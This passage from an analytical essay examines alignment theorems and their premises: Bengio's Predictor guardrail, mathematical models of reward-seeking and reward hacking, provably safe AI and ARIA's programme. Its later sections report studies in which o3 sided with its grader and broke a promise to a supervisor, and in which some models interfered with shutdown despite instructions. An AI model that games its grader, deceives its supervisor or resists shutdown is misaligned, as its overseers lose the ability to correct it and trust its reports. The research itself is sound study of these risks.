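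This calculation treats the errors as independent, but a network's errors often have a common cause. Suppose the 1,000 questions cover 100 chemicals, with a group of 10 questions on each. If the Predictor is mistaken about one chemical, it gets all 10 questions in that group wrong, and the probability that this is the dangerous group is 1/100. Bengio and colleagues exclude harms that come from honest, uncoordinated mistakes and limit the theorem to harms that need many deviations from the posterior, or very large ones. This restriction helps, but the rarity of dangerous Predictors still depends on how a network's errors are correlated, which counting combinations can't establish.

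### Can training favour what nobody rewards?

The other factor, $C_{\text{bad}}$, should be small because training contains no signal that points towards danger. But training can increase a property without rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how this happens with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes between generations:

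$$\Delta \bar{T} = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, T).$$

Here $T$ measures a trait of an answer, $\bar{T}$ is its average, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step changes the answer's probability. Suppose 20% of a language model's answers flatter the user. The developer rewards only correct answers, but the flattering ones are correct more often, so one step multiplies their probability by 1.4 and the probability of the others by 0.9. Flattery rises from 20% to 28%. The covariance gives the same increase of 8 percentage points, since $0.2\times0.8\times(1.4-0.9)=0.08$.

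The equation holds for any trait and any training step because it is only an accounting identity. It also applies to a population of possible Predictors, with danger as the trait. Consequence invariance removes the direct reason for a positive covariance, but danger could still correlate with something useful, such as skill at long-range planning. Bengio and colleagues accept this and assume in the theorem that such accidental enrichment stays limited. They give reasons to expect that it will, but do not derive it from the objective.

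They also reply to the objection that a network might develop an internal planner with its own goals. They say that whatever causes the dangerous answers, the pattern of answers has to be just as coordinated and therefore just as rare. This is a good reply if rarity among random networks is what matters, but it is less convincing if training reliably produces such a planner, because $C_{\text{bad}}$ would then be enormous.

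| Condition | What it concerns | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior is the only minimum | Objective | By proof, once somebody writes the objective down |
| No reward or selection for consequences | Objective and developers' conduct | By inspecting the code and the choice of versions |
| Neutral prior and data | Target | By audit, though rigged data may be subtle |
| The posterior recognizes the hazard | Target | By testing on known hazards |
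| Small $R_{\text{shell}}$ | Random networks | By sampling, but only down to modest rarity |
| Small $C_{\text{bad}}$ | What optimization finds | By comparing many small networks before and after training |

Sampling is weak evidence that dangerous networks are extremely rare. If researchers test 1,000 random networks in one band and find none dangerous, they can be 95% confident only that the dangerous share is below about 0.3%. Multiplying that limit by a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of 1,000 gives a bound of about 300%, which guarantees nothing.

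The fourth condition in the table is easy to overlook. The theorem defines danger by the posterior's probabilities. If the data contain no sign that a new pathogen is dangerous, releasing instructions for making it can therefore count as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards.

The theorem doesn't establish the conclusion in LawZero's announcement (2026) that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the theorem's bound is the same at every level of accuracy. A perfectly accurate Predictor matches the posterior, so the guardrail is safe if the posterior recognizes the hazard. Short of perfect accuracy, a Predictor could become more accurate on average while making its few remaining errors where they do the most harm. LawZero does add that the result rests on assumptions and doesn't cover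 misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems that act on the Predictor's answers.

Some of the difficulty moves to those larger systems. If publishing a forecast of a bank run would cause one, then "a run is likely" and "a run is unlikely" may each be accurate if published. The framework leaves the choice between them to code outside the Predictor. Somebody still has to choose between outcomes, but people can inspect the criteria that the code follows.

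Bengio and colleagues use the labels "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow from stated definitions and requirements, and "claim" or "assumption" for the rest. A proof assistant could check the theorems and propositions. The safety argument depends mostly on the sparsity of dangerous Predictors, which is neither a theorem nor a proposition.

### When reward-seeking pays

The Predictor's rules exclude reinforcement learning that rewards an AI system for its effects on the world. Developers use such training widely, so it matters what it tends to produce. Turner had argued that a trained agent need not have reward as its goal. A 2026 forum post, *Physics of RL*, examines when training would produce a reward-seeker, loosely defined as a model that, across many tasks, habitually reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning. A model that had memorized a good action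 for every situation in training would score well without being a reward-seeker.

The post divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. In environment $i$, meaning one type of training task with its own scoring, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_i] = p_i s_i + (1-p_i)\,\ell_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of reward-seeking, $s_i$ is the average reward when the model does it, and $\ell_i$ is the average reward when it uses skills local to that environment. If training follows the slope of this expression, the log-odds of reward-seeking change at a rate proportional to

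$$p_i(1-p_i)(s_i-\ell_i).$$

Reward-seeking grows while it earns more reward than the local skill. But the local skill improves too, and faster the more the model uses it. If reward-seeking starts at 1%, the local skill gets 99% of the practice and may close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves much faster.

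Adding environments speeds up reward-seeking relative to local skills if reasoning about reward transfers between environments and local skills don't. Suppose there are $N$ identical environments, and a fraction $c$ of each one's push towards reward-seeking carries over to every other. The pushes add up, so reward-seeking spreads $1+(N-1)c$ times as fast as in one environment, while each local skill improves at the same speed as before.

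In simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed from each other, reward-seeking again increased with variety if it initially earned more on average than the local skills and transferred at least as well. The rarer it was initially, the more environments it needed, and the relationship was roughly linear on a log-log plot. The post lists several assumptions as unrealistic, including that improving a local skill never helps a reward-seeking attempt.

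Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes up the same question with a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which splits the change in a trait into measurable training pressures. Teun van der Weij and coauthors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research report verifying the framework in experiments on several kinds of reinforcement learning. They aim to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause.

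### A simple version with numbers

Suppose a general strategy starts with probability 0.0001 and works in every environment, so a whole training run multiplies its weight by $e^8$, or about 2,981. A specific strategy starts at 0.1 but works in only one environment. If the developer splits the same amount of training over $N$ environments, the specific strategy gets only $1/N$ of the reinforcement and grows by $e^{8/N}$. The results are weights, which we have to rescale to get probabilities:

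- With 2 environments, the general strategy's weight is 0.30 and the specific one's is 5.46, so the specific strategy wins easily.
- With 10 environments, the weights are 0.30 and 0.22, so the general strategy wins.

This agrees with the equations above in one respect. When reasoning about reward transfers perfectly, $c$ is 1 and reward-seeking spreads $N$ times as fast as in one environment. Keeping compute fixed divides every speed by $N$, so the general strategy spreads at speed 1 and the specific one at $1/N$. The Price equation gives the same result. If these are the only two strategies and $p$ is the general one's share, each small part of the training run raises $p$ in proportion to the covariance between reinforcement and being the general strategy, which is $p(1-p)(8-8/N)$.

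The general strategy wins when $8-8/N$ exceeds the logarithm of the ratio between the starting probabilities. That ratio matters a great deal:

| General strategy starts at | Specific strategy starts at | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the general strategy reaches a weight of only 0.03, which is less than the specific one had before training. The outcome also depends on the amount of growth, and the mathematics doesn't determine that or the starting weights. With starting weights of 0.0001 and 0.1, the general strategy needs 8 environments to win if the growth figure is 8, and 76 if it is 7. If the figure is 6, the general strategy never wins.

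The simple version also overstates how fast rare strategies grow, because it assumes a constant rate. In the log-odds formula above, the rate is proportional to $p_i$ when $p_i$ is small, since a model learns little from attempts it rarely makes. A strategy that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long to become common. If the effects of different environments add up, it needs about ten times as many environments to become common in the same time, which gives the straight line that *Physics of RL* found. The post assumes that training runs until nothing changes, so in its model enough variety can always overcome a strategy's initial rarity. That isn't guaranteed with a fixed training budget.

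### Other general strategies

A reader of *Physics of RL* remarked that arithmetic probably generalizes well across environments too, and isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of reading the instructions carefully and trying to do what they ask. Suppose this sincere strategy starts at 0.05, reward-seeking starts at 0.0001, and both grow by $e^8$. The sincere strategy remains 500 times as common, however many environments there are. So the prediction about variety implies that general strategies will tend to beat specific ones, but not that reward-seeking will beat other general strategies. To beat them, it has to earn more reward or start out more common.

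It might well earn more where the scoring is faulty. The research group Geodesic studied a single task on which a model can either work faithfully or resort to reward hacking. Hacking always works and earns 1. Faithful attempts succeed 80% of the time, so they earn 0.8 on average. In this model, each training step changes a strategy's score by an amount proportional to

$$\pi_k\,(r_k-\bar{r}),$$

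where $\pi_k$ is the strategy's probability, $r_k$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the current average reward. Suppose the model starts by working faithfully 30% of the time, hacking 10% of the time and otherwise failing. The average reward is 0.34, so faithful work gains 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.138 and hacking gains 0.1 × 0.66 = 0.066. Faithful work grows twice as fast, even though hacking pays better, because the model tries it more often.

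This reverses once the failures are gone. At 90% faithful work and 10% hacking, the average reward is 0.82. Faithful work now loses 0.018 per step, and hacking gains the same amount. With enough further training, hacking always comes to dominate in this model. A good starting point therefore delays the bad outcome, and whether the delay is long enough depends on when the developer stops training.

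If two strategies earn the same reward, training increases the more common one's lead. Geodesic applies this to motives: a model that completes coding tasks to help the user and one that completes them to get reward may behave the same throughout training but differently elsewhere. In Geodesic's example, whichever motive was more common at the start takes over. With random sampling, however, a few lucky early attempts can decide which strategy dominates. Geodesic warns that none of this proves anything about language models. Its mathematical model also has only one task, so it can't show the effect of task variety.

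A reward-seeker isn't necessarily dangerous. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, its author agreed that such a model could behave well outside training if it chose its actions by predicting what a good grader would reward. The worrying reward-seekers are those that behave well only while somebody is grading them.

The author considers it hopeless to test the theory on existing training runs and proposes building small test cases instead. Researchers would choose tasks on which thinking about reward helps a language model by a known amount, and fine-tune the model to think about reward at a chosen starting rate. They would then train it on one task at a time to measure how much the change carries over to other tasks, and finally train it on larger and larger sets of tasks. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should be able to start at lower rates and still take over as the sets grow. Other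 researchers have begun to measure reward-seeking in existing models, though vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to reproduce an earlier positive result on a different model.

Starting rates are hard to measure when they are low. A strategy with a probability of 0.0001 appears about 10 times in 100,000 attempts. If the program that searches the transcripts for reward-seeking has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it will also produce about 100 false alarms, and somebody will have to read all the flagged transcripts to find the 10 real cases.

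## Attempts to check the assumptions themselves, 2024 to 2026

Searching transcripts for a rare strategy tests one premise about one model. More ambitiously, some researchers want to describe the relevant part of the physical world mathematically, so that a proof about an AI system also covers what the system does to the people and machines around it.

### Proofs about the physical world

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed that powerful AI should run only with a machine-checkable proof that it meets requirements written by people. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro made the 2008 argument about self-preservation. Under their plan, the software carries the proof, and tamper-resistant hardware checks it and blocks any software without a valid one. The plan allows an AI system to write both the program and the proof.

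They apply this to a terrorist group that wants to release an engineered virus. The AI that designs molecules would not output the design without a proof that it was safe for humans. The DNA synthesizer would need its own proof before making the virus, and the drone would need one before flying. Each of these proofs needs a definition of "safe", and the first also needs a description of what viruses do to people.

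Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a safety property can't be proved from a set of axioms, some case satisfies the axioms but violates the property. A powerful enough AI might find and exploit that violation.

This works for a program on a finite computer if the axioms describe both completely. It works less well for a laboratory. Suppose the axioms describe the locks but not whether the freezer contains viruses. Nobody can then prove that a burglar would leave without any, even if the real freezer is empty, because a laboratory with viruses in its freezer would also fit the description. So a missing proof may mean only that the description is incomplete. Even when there is a proof, it protects people only if the description is true.

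In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), David Dalrymple and his coauthors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, divided the task into three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. It allows for uncertainty, including the kind that nobody can express as a single probability.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

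The words "relative to the world model" limit what the certificate is worth. If $H$ is the event that the system does serious harm and $M$ is the event that the model is right in every respect that matters, then

$$\Pr(H) \le \Pr(H \mid M) + \Pr(\text{not } M).$$

Suppose the certificate shows that the first term is at most one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The total risk could be slightly over 1%. Proving a bound of one in a billion instead would hardly change that total, but halving the chance of a modeling error would nearly halve it. Dalrymple and his coauthors can reduce the second term by using cautious ranges instead of exact probabilities, but the true probabilities still have to lie inside those ranges.

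### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

Later in 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that such proofs would not protect anyone from the most serious AI threats in the near future. One of his examples is the Mars rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021. Engineers had formally verified part of its landing computer. Their proof ruled out certain design errors but didn't cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of Mars missions' failure risk to software, and notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed. On those figures, removing every software fault would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

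He thought biology would be far harder. He argued that to prove a new virus was harmless, we would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We would also need to know the body's initial state. Google researchers had mapped a cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

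Dickson's last objection is that even if a proof about a DNA synthesizer is correct, a buyer still has to find out whether it describes the machine on her bench, which could have hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine that runs it at all.

Omohundro agreed with most of these points but drew a different conclusion. He replied that engineers can design new systems that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. He added that physicists already know the laws behind all ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on them. He also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, a forecast that has turned out to be too cautious.

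The argument from physics is the weaker part of the reply. Knowing the equations for electrons doesn't help much in predicting an epidemic. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres and for fluids, and usually find them by measurement instead of deriving them from particle physics.

The argument from design is better. Suppose a DNA synthesizer makes only sequences on an approved list. Engineers could prove, without simulating a cell, that its software never releases an unlisted sequence. So some useful guarantees about biology don't require the model that Dickson considers out of reach. But biologists would still have to decide which sequences were safe enough to list, and the machine couldn't make a useful new sequence until they listed it.

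Another objection was that harm can occur outside the verified system. A program might send ordinary requests to someone else's database and trigger an unknown bug. A proof that ruled this out would need to include a description of every database the program could reach. Omohundro then described a narrower aim, which was to build infrastructure that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break into. This seems achievable and is close to what cryptographers already do. Such infrastructure wouldn't stop a hostile AI that built its own equipment elsewhere, a problem Omohundro called potentially huge.

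Some critics accept the method but object to the claims people make for it. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said he quite likes formal verification but has seen many papers that substantially over-claim. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are fundamental. He proves that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Omohundro's reply applies here too, since engineers who can choose what to build can avoid the hard cases.

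### Have world models become cheaper?

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate for automated verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The test removes some of the hints that the checker needs from a program written in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and an AI model has to supply them. The 96% figure counts a task as solved if any of several models solved it. In the results table of *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best single model solved 89.2% of the 782 tasks, so the best model's failure rate fell from about 32% to 11%.

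Tegmark uses "vericoding" to mean a harder task, in which a person writes only the specification and the AI writes both the program and the proof. In 2025, success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark expected them to improve soon, and AI systems have since become much better at writing Lean proofs.

In all these tests, somebody had already supplied the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that the Dafny test doesn't measure whether models can repair a faulty specification. The test doesn't involve a world model either, because a Dafny program that sorts a list has no physical surroundings to describe.

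The best evidence about world models comes from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would check other AI agents against a formal world model and safety specifications (ARIA, 2025). Nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One wanted to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid.

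The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a competition to fund a specialized machine-learning team because he would probably have chosen nobody, since he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills soon. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and decided to concentrate on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use.

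ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for better defences against cyberattacks, not to the difficulty of world modeling. But the change moves the programme's first demonstrations to an area where the model can be very close to the real system. A firewall is a program, and its specification can define exactly which messages it may let through, while a power grid also depends on the weather and on when people plug in their cars.

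The existing projects will run to completion, and one of them gives some idea of how much work it takes to build a world model. To model the supply of medicines, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. An AI system could turn the interviews into equations in minutes, but somebody would still have to find out whether warehouses operate as their managers describe. I know of no figure for world models comparable to the rise from 68% to 96%.

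Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, likewise writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that as verification scales up, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that would show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a formal model. Ammann also treats Dickson's identity problem as unsolved. Whoever receives a proof still needs good reason to think that it is about the system in question.

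Another tool would monitor a running system and check whether events are consistent with the world model. Suppose a model of a power grid implies that voltage drops occur on average once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor records three in a week. If the model is right and the drops are independent, the chance of three or more in 168 hours is about 0.0007. The operators should suspect the model and switch to a simpler, safer controller. Such a monitor directly tests how well the model fits reality, but only for measured quantities. It would be unlikely to reveal an error about storms that come once in 50 years until one arrived.

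### Changing o3's beliefs about its grader

Premises about what training produces need a different kind of check. Mathematical models of reinforcement learning in *Physics of RL* and related work suggest that training can make a language model more inclined to do whatever it expects will earn reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happened to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had access to four versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training.

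A model that aims to please its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, normally behaves like one that aims to help its users. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made the two aims conflict. They trained each version of o3 on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented certain grader preferences as fact. They did not describe these preferences in the prompt because models often recognize such a prompt as a test.

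For example, one copy of a model learned that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If $f$ is the use of double quotation marks, the grader gap is

$$\operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}),$$

where $R$ is how often the copy does $f$, and $\operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to mention both parties. In early trials with only one, models tended to assume that everybody else wanted the same thing.

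The experiment used three choices of coding style that have no right answer, and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Testing each of the six pairs of authorities on all three choices, in both directions, took 36 fine-tuned copies of each version, or 144 in total. Højmark and colleagues ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader over each other authority grew from the earliest version to the latest. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. These gaps are a useful control, because they should also have grown if later versions had simply been better at absorbing documents. The rise in the grader's advantage was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

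They then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
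| Early version | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The beliefs about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report.

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% doesn't show that believing the grader rewards finished tasks made it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior, and it then kept its promises even though its developer's leadership supposedly wanted the task done. This is partly encouraging, since a model like this will be honest when it expects a grader to reward honesty, but it raises a worry about what the model does when it expects otherwise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*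 (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking a late version for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had trained two open models to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after the training. In the other, which Redwood had independently judged to have learned to cheat less thoroughly, it rose from 2 to 15. The method did less well with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

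This supports the premise that a trained model can act on its beliefs about reward, and shows that the tendency grew during at least one run. It doesn't test the claim that more varied tasks cause the growth, because nobody changed the variety while keeping everything else fixed. It also doesn't refute Alexander Turner's argument that reward need not be a trained agent's goal, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or uses it to get something else.

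The researchers expect reward-seeking to increase in later models, but they base this forecast on four points from one run, mostly with short programming tasks. Their method may also stop working, because a more capable model might detect that its beliefs were planted and hide the behavior. If a future model shows no gap, researchers will have to find out whether it ignores the grader or the documents failed to change its beliefs.

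### Models that resist shutdown

In "Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs" (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish studied the behavior central to the off-switch game. They gave language models simple tasks on a computer and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. How often they interfered depended on the wording and position of the instruction.

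These results disprove the claim that machines will resist shutdown only if somebody programs them to protect themselves. They are in the direction the power-seeking theorems predict, but they don't support the theorems' premise that an agent's goals are spread evenly over possible outcomes. The developers had trained these models to finish tasks, and that alone could explain the results.

The off-switch theorem also still holds, because it assumes a robot that cares only about the human's benefit and believes she knows what that is. A model that disables the switch may have a goal of its own, or may be overconfident that the user wants the task finished. In either case, designers can't assume that ordinary training will produce the deference built into Nayebi's agent.

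The study doesn't show how later models behave. Developers can train a model to pass this particular test, and the o3 results suggest that a model may allow shutdown because it thinks a grader is watching and will reward it for doing so. Researchers could combine the two experiments by planting opposite beliefs in models about whether graders reward accepting shutdown, then comparing how the models behave.

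### Four responses to a doubtful premise

People who doubt a theorem's premise can measure whether it holds, test the theorem's predictions, look for a proof from a weaker premise, or build a system for which the premise is true. Which approach is suitable depends on the kind of premise.

| Response | Example | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the premise | Changing o3's beliefs about its grader | Facts about present systems | Future systems |
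| Test a prediction | Shutdown experiments | Whether the conclusion holds in the cases tried | Which premises are responsible |
| Weaken the premise | Replacing optimal agents with retargetable ones | Whether an idealization matters | Premises that the conclusion really needs |
| Build the system to fit | Verified operating-system software | Properties of the part that engineers design | The surroundings and the users |

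Critics of Milton Friedman's method of testing theories by their predictions objected that rival theories can predict the same result. Suppose a theory of power-seeking and the rival idea that models have merely learned to finish tasks are equally likely at first. If resistance to shutdown has a probability of 0.9 under the theory and 0.8 under the rival, observing it raises the theory's probability only from 50% to 53%. If the probability under the rival were 0.2 instead, the same observation would raise the theory's probability to 82%. The experiment proposed in *Physics of RL*, which increases the variety of training tasks step by step, is valuable because fewer rival theories predict its result.

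Weakening a premise works well for idealizations. Turner and Tadepalli, for example, replaced the premise that agents are optimal with one that researchers can test. But a weaker premise helps only if somebody can check it without already knowing whether the conclusion is true. In the debate about Aumann's theorem, the substitute for a common prior did not meet this condition, because it turned out to be the conclusion itself.

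Building the system to fit the proof's assumptions has the best record so far. One team verified seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. According to Ammann, verified components like it held up under sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew. The attackers could try things that the people who wrote the proof hadn't thought of, so the attacks also tested how well the model fit the real systems. Nayebi's corrigible agent and Bengio's Predictor are attempts to do the same for an AI system's goals, but nobody has yet built either at the scale of a frontier model.

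None of the four can settle a normative condition. A specification for a power grid must state how much blackout risk is acceptable, and the people affected will disagree. ARIA's programme funds research on using social choice theory to combine their views, so whoever designs the procedure will have to decide which of Arrow's conditions to give up.

### Theorems as guides to design

Defenders of alignment theorems can accept that no present system satisfies the premises. They can still say the theorems are useful to designers, who may learn from the off-switch game to keep a system uncertain about what people want, or from Carey's counterexample to keep the shutdown mechanism separate from everything else. Engineers can try such advice without believing the premises are exactly true.

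This is a reasonable defence, but advice from a simple model can be wrong in a slightly richer one. For instance, when both sides in the off-switch game have private information, telling the human more can make the robot defer less. So designers also need to know which changes to the model would reverse the advice, which they can learn from further theorems as well as experiments.

Critics object that a proof about a simple approximation of a large model gives no guarantee about the model itself. Suppose researchers extract a short, readable program that gives the same answers as a large neural network on 99.9% of requests, and prove that the program never gives dangerous instructions. If the network answers a million requests a day, about 1,000 of its answers will differ from the program's. The proof doesn't cover those answers, and an attacker would look for requests that produce them.

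The objection is right if the company deploys the network, but Tegmark proposes deploying the program instead. He compares the network to a researcher who invents a better way to fly a rocket to a space station. Nobody puts the researcher on board to steer; the researcher writes the method down as code, and other people verify it. The proof then applies to the program that runs, though how much of the network's ability the program keeps is an open question. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that a system might have to reach AGI before it could convert all its knowledge this way, which some researchers think would be too late. They suggested that a second AI could study the first one's network and extract the knowledge sooner.

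Even if the extraction works, someone still has to write the specification. A rocket's specification can refer to position, speed and fuel, but there is no comparable one for a doctor's advice to a frightened patient. As long as neural networks do such work better than verified programs, people will want to use them for it.
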